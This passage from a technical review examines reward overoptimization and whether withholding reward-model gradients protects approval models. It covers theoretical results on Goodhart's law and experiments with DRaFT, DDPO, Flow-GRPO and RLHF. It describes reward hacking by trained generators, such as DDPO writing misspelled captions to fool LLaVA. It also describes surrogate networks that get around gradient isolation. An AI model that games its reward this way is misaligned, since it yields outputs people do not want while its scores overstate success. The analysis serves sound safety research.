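| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With the bonuses, true approval peaks at about 1.6 and then falls back to its starting level, while the winner's score climbs past 1,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) named this outcome in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and proved that it is general. Their proof covers selection that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. If error is independent of true approval and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold without limit returns average true approval to its starting level. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and true approval has no upper bound, average true approval rises without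 limit.

A KL penalty does not prevent the heavy-tailed outcome. In the example, one output in a trillion has a bonus above a million points. An optimizer could raise the share of such outputs to one in 10,000, which would add at least 100 points to the average score. The KL divergence would be less than 0.002 nats, because 99.99% of the outputs would be as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that with any heavy-tailed score, some policy (a rule, possibly random, for producing outputs) achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

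El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They find the weak form when true approval has an upper limit and the error is exponential. In that case, true approval rises and then levels off. With power-law errors they find the strong form, in which true approval rises and then falls back to its starting level. By their rough rule for heavier tails, a measure with a 0.9 correlation to the goal can become counterproductive when it is used to select less than about the top half. By the same rule, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

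True approval can rise again after it falls. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves for it as n grows: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or a steady fall. The curve can also turn twice, so their theorem is too broad in allowing at most one turning point for any true reward. Suppose people like only outputs whose scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th. The chance that they like the highest-scoring output is then 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations also suggest a second rise when the error is log-normal, though they warn that these calculations may be unreliable.

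The evidence so far suggests that real approval models do not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random tokens and some written by a chatbot. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, and one was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too but do not prove it, and a sample of this size contains little information about events rarer than one in 100,000.

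### When errors favor bad outputs

In the bonus example, true approval cannot fall below its starting level because the flaw is unrelated to quality, but many real errors are related to it. For example, popular approval models for pictures often miss visual artifacts that people dislike. If a score favors a bad feature, harder selection makes the winner worse than a random output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that if the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors, selection can drive true approval toward minus infinity, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true approval.

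El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated selection without gradients. In their model, a program recommends items to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever it has already shown, and the measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates this drift. They drew 100,000 random settings for the program, across which the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting got 56,539 on the true goal. The model is very simplified, as they acknowledge, but it shows that selection alone can lead to a very poor choice.

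Light tails give no protection once error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true approval is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This error has light tails and averages zero at every level of approval, but nearly all the very high scores still go to mediocre outputs, because only they can be overrated. The average true approval of the selected outputs therefore never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out to 1.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and includes a case in which true approval falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality probably explains the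 decline that Gao and colleagues observed. If so, how the errors relate to quality matters at least as much as how large they are.

### How rarely a score is safe to optimize

An approval model's errors would be harmless if raising its score never lowered true approval. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a score unhackable. A score is hackable if, for some pair of policies, the score favors one and true approval favors the other. This definition applies whatever path an optimizer takes and whether or not it reaches a maximum.

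This condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a generator can produce pictures A, B and C, with true approval of 2, 1 and 0. The approval model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0, which is the right order. A generator that makes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 in both score and true approval. Switching to B every time raises the average score to 1.5 but lowers true approval to 1. The approval model ranks every picture correctly and is still hackable, because its scores understate how much better A is than B.

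Skalse and colleagues proved that for almost any two reward functions, some change in policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function is constant. A policy's average score is a weighted sum of individual rewards, and changing the policy changes the weights. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal according to the score does not help, because even a small region of policies contains such changes.

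A flawed score can be safe when the optimizer has only a finite list of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which its owner values equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Leaving rooms out of the score is safe here only if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room that counts.

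Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that a hackable score is far from certain to lead to hacking. In the example with three pictures, best-of-n would do no harm, since it would pick A whenever A came up. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which considers only scores that correlate with true reward on the original system's outputs. Such a score is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on true reward than the original system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs. By this standard, the score in the example with normal errors is not hackable, and the one in the example with rare bonuses is borderline, since true approval returns to its starting level but not below it.

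### A ceiling on what any method can gain

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true approval an optimizer can gain at all. In their model, every possible response i has a true reward Rᵢ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt. Annotators compare M pairs of responses. A policy sees all the comparisons and the list of suitable answers, and picks a response J. The base policy, which stands for the original generator, picks without any information about the rewards. K is the KL budget, the most by which the policy may diverge from the base policy on average, in nats. The gain Δ is the average true reward of the chosen response minus μ. Aouad and colleagues proved that

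Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K has a short proof. Let P be the joint distribution of rewards, comparisons and chosen response under the policy, and P₀ the same under the base policy. The two differ only in how the choice depends on the data, so the KL divergence of P from P₀ is at most K. For any quantity f, a standard inequality states that

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + log E_P₀[e^f].

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. Subtracting the KL divergence from E_P[f] gives the average under P of log(e^f · P₀/P). This average is at most the logarithm of the average under P of e^f · P₀/P, which equals log E_P₀[e^f].

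Now take f = t(R_J − μ), where t is any positive number. Its average under P is tΔ. The base policy chooses without information about the rewards, so under P₀ the chosen reward is an ordinary normal draw, and log E_P₀[e^f] is t²σ²/2. Therefore tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

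The proof uses only the policy's KL divergence and the spread of true rewards, so it covers a generator trained by reward backpropagation, one trained by policy gradient, and best-of-n. In the example with normal errors, where σ is 1, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and so can raise true approval by at most 2.69. Selecting on true approval would raise it by 2.51, and selecting on the flawed score raised it by 1.77. In the example with rare bonuses, an optimizer could add 100 points to the score with a KL divergence under 0.002 nats, but at that divergence no method could raise true approval by more than about 0.06.

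The part with M reflects how much the policy can learn from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for a given prompt. The policy has no information about any other response, so on average those are worth μ. At best it picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which on average exceeds the mean by at most roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ceiling is 3.90σ, and a KL budget above 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 5,400 draws, does not raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the ceiling only to 4.07σ.

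This limit also applies to someone who holds the approval model's weights. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a proxy reward contains no information about true rewards beyond what the comparisons supply, and the theorem already covers policies that use every comparison directly. Reward gradients can therefore raise the score more efficiently, but they cannot raise true approval above the limit. Real approval models start from pretrained networks that may already encode something about human preferences, which the theorem does not account for. The theorem also limits only the gain in true approval and does not predict a decline. Aouad and colleagues constructed comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, and they tested the predicted growth with M on language models.

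### Optimizers that stop short

Several of these results describe extremes: an unlimited threshold, the policy with the highest possible score, or a policy that exists but that training may never find. Real optimizers stop well before reaching such extremes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome under a KL penalty depends on how training unfolds, and they consider the catastrophic policies less likely than ones where both score and KL divergence grow. The selection method might still matter because it could determine where the optimizer stops.

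Part of the theory applies even before selection reaches an extreme. The normal example gives the overestimate at every n, the ceiling applies at every K, and most of the damage in the bonus example occurs between 100 and 10,000 queries. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that as n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to select outputs on which learned and true rewards disagree, although it performs optimally by one standard when n is well chosen.

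Stopping early does make a difference, however. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a fully capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for what its designer wants does worse than one that acts without any information, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. The proxy needs this much because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so the proxy has to be right about a huge number of them. They also prove "Goldilocks' Law", which says that with the right restraint on optimization, even a proxy containing very little information can lead to better results than acting without any. If an optimizer makes less progress for the same effort under gradient isolation, the isolation may keep it near that favorable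 range. A cap on queries would do the same, but in both cases the protection ends when the optimizer is able to continue.

A weak optimizer is also an unreliable safeguard, because optimizers can improve suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite the example of a simulated running robot. A better optimizer discovered cartwheeling, which earned so much more reward than earlier behavior that it broke the simulator. This is partly why they chose a definition that makes no assumption about the optimizer.

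A more serious problem is the assumption that an optimizer treats outputs with equal scores alike. Best-of-n does, but it can choose only among outputs the generator produces. If the flaw in the bonus example occurred once in a trillion outputs, 10,000 draws would have a one-in-100-million chance of including it. An optimizer with reward gradients might follow a small gradient to the flaw. Its outputs would then contain more error than best-of-n outputs with the same score. A policy gradient falls somewhere in between, because it shifts the generator toward high scores and then samples again from the new distribution.

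Kwa and colleagues used gradients to search for token sequences that Starling 7B, one of their two reward models, would score highly. The best one they found had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the chatbot Llama 2, so no amount of sampling from Llama 2 would have found it. Yet it scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33, so the reward model did not overrate it by much. Producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02, far less than ordinary selection gains for the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so much larger errors may exist.

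## Experiments on image generators: gradients and scores against the same reward

Theory does not settle whether reward gradients lead an optimizer to errors that sampling would never reach. Image generators are well suited to testing this, because researchers can train the same generator against the same approval model with or without its gradients. Many of these experiments use the LAION aesthetic predictor, which estimates how highly people would rate a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Its developer fitted a linear formula to 176,000 human ratings. The formula takes its input from CLIP, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content.

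The aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so a beautiful picture can score just as well when it shows the wrong thing. Researchers therefore also track a second approval model's score during training, often that of ImageReward, which takes both the prompt and the picture. If the aesthetic score rises while the ImageReward score falls, the generator has probably begun to exploit the aesthetic predictor. These comparisons use ImageReward as a stand-in for true approval, although it also makes errors.

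### How DRaFT and DDPO train a generator

The diffusion models in these experiments usually take 50 denoising steps. At each step, a network predicts how much of the current picture is noise, and subtracting that prediction gives a rough guess at the finished picture. The sampler moves part of the way toward the guess and repeats, so the layout emerges early and the fine detail late. Some samplers are deterministic, so the starting noise determines the picture, while others add a little fresh noise at every step.

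*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, whose full version carries the reward gradient back through every denoising step. To save memory, Clark and colleagues stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest as needed. They also kept the original network's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.

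In the DRaFT experiments, gradients exploded as they passed back through more steps, and results got worse when the backward pass covered more than ten. Going back through only the last step was the most efficient use of computation. This version still changes the whole picture, because the same added weights act at every step. A refinement called DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast by adding fresh noise to the finished picture, repeating the last step, and combining the reward gradients from the repeats.

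DDPO, from Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treats denoising as a game of 50 moves. Before each move, the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, xₜ. The move is the choice of a slightly cleaner picture, xₜ₋₁, and the score arrives only after the last move. DDPO needs a sampler that adds fresh noise, which gives each move its Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and variance σₜ². The policy-gradient estimate from one picture is

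r(x₀) · Σₜ ∇_θ log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ),

and each term in the sum is (xₜ₋₁ − μ)/σₜ² multiplied by the derivative of μ with respect to the weights. Black and colleagues subtract the average score for the prompt from r(x₀) and rescale the result. If a picture scores above average, training therefore shifts each μ toward the random move that the sampler happened to make. If the picture scores below average, training shifts each μ away from it.

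### The results of 2023

Clark and colleagues compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries. Black supplied the DDPO figures after rerunning the experiment because the original code had a bug.

The pictures improved at first, but the generator eventually collapsed and made very similar high-scoring pictures. Clark and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the reward. They consider a fast optimizer useful partly because it exposes such flaws early, so developers can fix them.

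DDPO produced exploits too. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, the generator ended up making high-frequency noise. This is weak evidence about approval models, since noise really is hard to compress. Their counting experiment is more informative. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a second program set the reward by measuring how well the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to put writing in the picture. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA's descriptions matched the writing, so the score rose even though the count was wrong.

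Black and colleagues report on their project page that the generator eventually destroys any meaningful content in the picture, whichever of their objectives it is optimized for. For their illustrations, they picked by eye the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

Black and colleagues also trained one generator on four prompts with ImageReward as the reward, and checked it with the aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 queries. They considered this overoptimization neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

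Both methods led to hacking, but these results do not show whether they were equally prone to it. A slow optimizer can look safe only because it has not yet raised the score much. A fair comparison has to measure separately how much each method raises the score per query, how good its pictures are at equal scores, and what happens if training continues.

### Progress per query

Later work reproduced DRaFT's early advantage in speed. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 animal prompts. DRaFT took 1.7 hours of processor time to reach an aesthetic score of 7.22, while DDPO took 72 hours to reach 6.84.

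But access to gradients does not guarantee fast progress. Black and colleagues compared DDPO with universal guidance, which leaves the generator's weights alone and uses the reward gradient to steer each picture during generation. For the prompt "wolf", universal guidance raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO raised it to 6.63 after 20,000 queries.

Newer methods that use only scores have closed much of the gap. The best evidence comes from *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026), which used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. Flow-matching models are close relatives of diffusion models. Their network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move.

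McAllister and colleagues compared against Flow-GRPO, which adapts DDPO's approach to flow models. For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of pictures and compares each score with the group's average. It then shifts the model's velocities toward the random noise that the sampler added while making the better pictures. Most of that noise was unrelated to the score. McAllister and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the individual updates may lower the score, even though the updates raise it on average.

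Finite-difference flow optimization generates pictures in pairs. Both pictures start from the same noise, and a modest amount of randomness during generation makes their details differ while the layout stays mostly the same. The approval model scores both. Training then adjusts the velocities at every step toward ΔR · Δx, where Δx is the difference between the two pictures and ΔR is the difference between their scores. If the second of two cat pictures has sharper whiskers and scores 0.2 higher, the update points toward sharper whiskers. Swapping the pictures reverses both signs and leaves the product unchanged, so it always points from the lower-scoring picture to the higher-scoring one.

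The main comparison used a reward that combined PickScore with a vision-language model's answer to whether the picture matched its caption. The new method reached a chosen level of this reward 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO, measured in processor hours. When training used 10 denoising steps instead of 40, it was 5 times faster.

Some of that difference comes from the software. The official Flow-GRPO code took 2,737 seconds per round of training and the new method took 1,626, although both scored 864 pictures per round. Allowing for this, the new method needed about 11 times fewer queries with 40 steps and about 3 times fewer with 10. Neither method uses reward gradients, so a good part of the inefficiency that had seemed to come from lacking them came from a noisy algorithm.

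In the test most directly relevant to gradient isolation, McAllister and colleagues replaced ΔR · Δx with the true reward gradient at the finished picture and kept the generator, the reward and the rest of the training procedure the same. They compared the results using the alignment score from OneIG-Bench, a separate benchmark that measures how well pictures match their prompts.

| What training used | Alignment after 200 rounds | Best alignment |
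|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Score differences between paired pictures | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| True reward gradient at the finished picture | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| True reward gradient, carried back through the sampling steps | 66.69 | 68.78 |

The true gradient did no better than the score differences, either after 200 rounds or at its best. Each entry is a single number without an error margin, so the half-point gap is best treated as a tie. The last row shows the same trouble that Clark and colleagues had with long backward passes, and is little evidence about DRaFT's one-step version. A better sampler, with no other change, raised Flow-GRPO's best result to 82.94, so part of its deficit came from the sampler.

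The tie is surprising because the number of queries needed can, in theory, grow with the number of dimensions, yet one pair of pictures per prompt was enough. This is likely because the directions come from the generator, which produces changes that make sense in a picture, such as moving or swapping an object, rather than arbitrary ones.

The mathematical analysis by McAllister and colleagues supports this explanation. For a simplified version of the method, with small perturbations of size σ, the average update is approximately

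σ² J Jᵀ ∇R̃,

where R̃ is a smoothed version of the score. The matrix J describes how small changes to the noisy picture carry through to the finished one. Changes that the generator would remove during the remaining steps have little effect on J, and so contribute little to the update.

In a separate comparison on PickScore alone, the method scored 23.76 after generating 400,000 pictures, the best result among about nine methods. It beat ReFL, which uses reward gradients, though that comparison is approximate because McAllister and colleagues had to estimate how many pictures ReFL had used.

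The approval model does not have to return a number to be optimized against. In an experiment by McAllister and colleagues, one author spent about four hours choosing the better picture in each of 3,200 pairs, and the method trained on those choices over 50 rounds. They show the pictures improving but give no measurements. An approval model that reported only which of two outputs it preferred would supply the same kind of information.

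### Learned surrogates

An optimizer can also get around gradient isolation by training a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the approval model's scores. It gets the training data by submitting outputs and recording their scores. Because the optimizer has the surrogate's weights, it can compute the surrogate's gradients and use them to train the generator.

Kang and colleagues tested this with the aesthetic predictor as a black box and a budget of 15,360 queries. They worked in four rounds, starting with 1,024 queries and doubling the number each round. In every round they generated pictures, queried the predictor, updated the surrogate and trained the generator against it. They tried two methods of training on the surrogate's gradients: SEIKO, an earlier method designed for this situation, and their own, SQDF. For comparison, they also used a policy-gradient method to train the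 generator directly on the predictor's scores, with the same number of queries.

The policy gradient reached a true aesthetic score of 6.63. SEIKO reached 7.49 or 7.80, depending on how it handled the surrogate's uncertainty, and SQDF reached 7.87 with either approach. These scores come from the real predictor, so the surrogate's gradients also worked against the model it imitated. In a separate experiment with the real reward gradient, SQDF also reached 7.87, although on different prompts.

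The surrogate had an easy task here because it was a small network on top of CLIP, very similar in structure to the aesthetic predictor, which is a linear formula on top of CLIP. A large approval model of unknown design would probably take more queries to copy.

The surrogate could cause harm without being accurate everywhere. SEIKO's pictures had an ImageReward of −1.08 or −1.69, and the policy gradient's had −1.35, with large differences between runs. SQDF's stayed above 1. SEIKO and SQDF used the same kind of surrogate but had very different scores, which suggests that the training procedure mattered more than whether the gradients came from a copy.

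*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to generators that take only two denoising steps. Its method, LaSRO, learns a differentiable surrogate for the reward, so the original reward does not have to be differentiable. The surrogate works on the generator's compressed internal version of a picture instead of on the pixels.

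### Picture quality at equal scores

Lee and colleagues report enough measurements to compare methods at similar aesthetic scores. Their method, DAV, alternates between searching and training. The search draws several candidates for each denoising step, shifts them along the reward gradient, and favors those with a higher predicted score. DAV then trains the generator to reproduce what the search found. DAV can run without reward gradients, but Lee and colleagues used them for the aesthetic score.

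The table below orders their results by aesthetic score. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between pictures. TDPO is a policy-gradient method designed to resist overoptimization.

| Method | Reward gradients | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DRaFT with KL penalty | yes | 6.78 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| TDPO | no | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
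| DDPO | no | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DDPO with KL penalty | no | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DAV with KL penalty | yes | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| DRaFT | yes | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | yes | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The rows for plain DDPO and DRaFT depend on which checkpoint Lee and colleagues chose. They report the last one before severe overoptimization, epoch 400 for DDPO and epoch 40 for DRaFT, while TDPO and DAV ran for a fixed 100 epochs. By their judgment, then, both DDPO and DRaFT were near collapse. Across the three runs of each method, ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.19 is too small to be meaningful.

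Five of the methods ended with aesthetic scores between 6.78 and 6.99. Of these, the two that used reward gradients had the lowest and highest ImageReward. The three without gradients fell in between and had the lowest diversity. Those three do not stand out for the quality of their pictures, which they should if withholding gradients protected the approval model.

Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the aesthetic score and found that ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores while prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. They take this as a sign that gradient-based methods are vulnerable to overoptimization. DDPO, which does not use the reward model's gradients, never reached comparable scores. One could conclude that the lack of gradients kept DDPO from reaching the scores at which alignment and diversity fall.

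However, DDPO had less opportunity to get there, because Kang and colleagues trained it for 500 steps and the other methods for 2,000. They did this because 500 steps of DDPO took as long as 2,000 steps of SQDF. They also report that the diversity of DDPO's images collapsed quickly, so training did some damage even at the scores it reached.

Lee and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, measured what happens when DDPO training continues. Its ImageReward was 0.96 after 100 epochs, slightly better than before training, but fell to 0.67 after 300 and −0.44 after 500. Over the last 100 epochs, ImageReward fell by about 0.7 while the aesthetic score did not rise at all. Because DDPO lost so much ImageReward for a smaller aesthetic gain, its failure to reach a score of 8 is better explained by weak optimization than by protection from withholding gradients.

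Weak optimization can still be useful to someone with a fixed budget. After 100 epochs and 18 hours of processor time, DDPO had raised the aesthetic score to 6.08 without any loss of ImageReward. DRaFT could have run far past the point of collapse in that time. But a developer can avoid this by stopping DRaFT sooner, and an adversary with DDPO can let it run longer.

SQDF is evidence that gradients are not the problem. It predicts the finished picture from a partly denoised one, scores that prediction, and passes the reward gradient back through it to a single denoising step. It also gives less weight to early steps and penalizes KL divergence. Kang and colleagues found that, at equal rewards, it kept higher alignment and diversity than DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT, whether the reward was the aesthetic score or HPS.

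McAllister and colleagues compared their method with Flow-GRPO at training rounds where the two had about the same combined score. Diversity had fallen by about the same amount under both, but Flow-GRPO's pictures had drifted in style for every prompt the researchers tried. They attribute the drift to noise in Flow-GRPO's updates, which keeps changing the generator randomly until the score reaches a given level.

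Drift of this sort was harmless in the theoretical example with 1,000 dimensions, but a drift in style can matter to the user. An approval model may give almost the same score to a photograph and a cartoon, even when the user asked for a photograph. A noisy optimizer with access only to scores can therefore do more damage than a precise one that reaches the same score.

### When training continues

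With the combined reward, the pictures from finite-difference flow optimization looked best after about 200 rounds, or roughly 173,000 queries. After that, the colors became steadily more saturated and the pictures less varied. Eventually even PickScore, which was part of the reward, began to fall. This ordinary overoptimization happened without any reward gradient.

Flow-GRPO improved for about 500 rounds and then began to produce grid-like patterns. McAllister and colleagues show vertical stripes at round 600 and strong horizontal ones at round 830, across almost all prompts. Five rounds later the horizontal stripes were gone. Because the stripes disappeared, the researchers infer that the reward penalized them, but only weakly. At rounds 670 and 1,000, the generator produced images in a simple cartoon style for most prompts.

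They never saw such stripes with their own method, which used the same reward and also relied only on scores. The stripes therefore depended on the optimizer as well as the approval model. A noisy optimizer can drift where the penalty is weak, whereas a more precise optimizer follows the stronger slopes, which here led to oversaturated color.

Weak penalties for visible flaws seem to be common. Hong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with several different rewards often produced artifacts, which is consistent with how HPS performed on their pairs of clean and flawed pictures, where it was near chance. An optimizer can benefit from this weakness without a gradient, since flawed pictures turn up in ordinary samples and score as well as clean ones.

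Lee and colleagues also report a case outside image generation in which the gradient-free method optimized the reward further and did more harm. They trained a diffusion model to design DNA enhancers, short sequences that increase gene activity. The reward was a neural network's prediction of that activity. An independent classifier checked whether the sequences lie in stretches of DNA that the cell's machinery can reach, as working enhancers are expected to.

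In an experiment on DNA sequences, DDPO, which does not use the reward's gradients, trained in 14 hours on one processor, compared with 43 for DRAKES, which backpropagates the reward. DDPO also reached a higher predicted activity, 7.51 against 6.05, but its validity on the independent check was only 0.13, compared with 0.78 for DRAKES, and its sequences were much less varied. Because the two methods ended at different scores, this is not a comparison at equal reward, and validity varied widely between runs. Backpropagation is also less natural for DNA, which consists of discrete letters, than for pixels.

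### Exploits that sampling might miss

The best remaining argument for gradient isolation is that reward gradients lead to subtle exploits that sampling would miss. McAllister and colleagues warn that raw reward gradients can point toward effective ways of hacking the reward, and they count the smoothing in their method as an advantage. Lee and colleagues describe the gradients of learned rewards as sharp and brittle, and blame them for overoptimization under reward backpropagation. They attribute overoptimization under policy gradients to a tendency to concentrate on a single kind of high-scoring picture.

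If this argument is right, generators trained on gradients should raise the score by adding patterns to their pictures that people can't see. An experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that they make visible changes instead. The experiment used DRaFT to train a generator to make pictures of one animal that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, would mistake for another, such as a mouse for a cat. The generator gave the animals cat-like textures while leaving their shapes mostly intact, although an attacker who edits pixels directly can fool the classifier with invisible changes.

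Training a generator probably restricts the exploits that gradients can reach, because the optimizer adjusts weights shared across many prompts and starting points rather than individual pixels. In these experiments, it usually adjusts only a small set of added weights. It is hard to produce a pattern tailored to the exact pixels of one picture this way, but easy to produce a texture or color shift that works on every picture. Sampling can also discover textures and color shifts.

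The restriction does not apply to an optimizer that edits a finished picture directly. Such an optimizer can follow the reward gradient to changes that no generator would propose, so withholding the gradient should make a larger difference. This case applies more to screening submitted pictures with an approval model than to training a generator.

Sampling can also find exploits that are hard to reach by following the reward's gradient, such as DDPO's misspelled captions. Half a letter is unlikely to change LLaVA's description, so small changes to a picture without writing would seldom reveal that writing raises the reward. But image generators sometimes put writing in their pictures unprompted, and a policy gradient can then reinforce it. The reward also depended on LLaVA's text description, so ordinary backpropagation could not have computed its gradient.

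Replacing score differences with the true reward gradient is the closest available test of whether optimizing with gradients produces worse images. The change did not visibly reduce prompt alignment, but an alignment benchmark might miss a subtle pattern in the pixels. ImageReward might miss it too, since it missed even visible flaws in many of the pairs that Hong and colleagues assembled. Human judges would be more likely to notice flaws, and those in the study by Zhang and colleagues preferred pictures from policy-gradient training to those from reward backpropagation. That preference is the main evidence from people in favor of gradient isolation, but it does not show that the gradients were responsible.

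## Experiments on language models trained with scores alone

The standard way of training language models on human preferences never uses reward gradients, so chatbot developers seldom have to decide whether to withhold them. Studies of this training are therefore studies of gradient isolation, although researchers rarely describe them that way.

### Why standard training uses only scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, then train a reward model on human comparisons. Finally, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and a policy-gradient algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) lists PPO, RLOO and GRPO as the usual algorithms. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average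 for a group of answers to the same prompt, as Flow-GRPO does for pictures.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the basic update as the score-function estimator with a baseline. This update differentiates only the language model's log-probability, and the reward model supplies a number.

Language models are trained with scores alone for a practical reason. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of probabilities. Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, a token can't change by a small amount. A small change in the weights makes the word "good" a little more or less probable, but any particular answer either contains the word or doesn't. The chain rule therefore can't be used to calculate a gradient from the score back to the weights. *Entropy Aware Reward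 Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) states that sampling "breaks differentiability".

Nobody designed this isolation as a safeguard, and the developers usually hold the reward model's weights themselves. But the optimizer receives the same information as it would if they had deliberately withheld the gradients, so any overoptimization in standard RLHF happens without access to the reward model's gradients.

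### A reward model in place of people

Researchers have to measure true approval many times to see overoptimization, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy learns to predict the gold model's judgments as an approval model learns to predict people's, but here the researchers can check the true score of any answer.

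They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. They described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fit the gold score, measured from its starting level:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

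reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β how fast they erode. Researchers fit the two constants separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses the whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and loses its whole gain at about 24 million draws.

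Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

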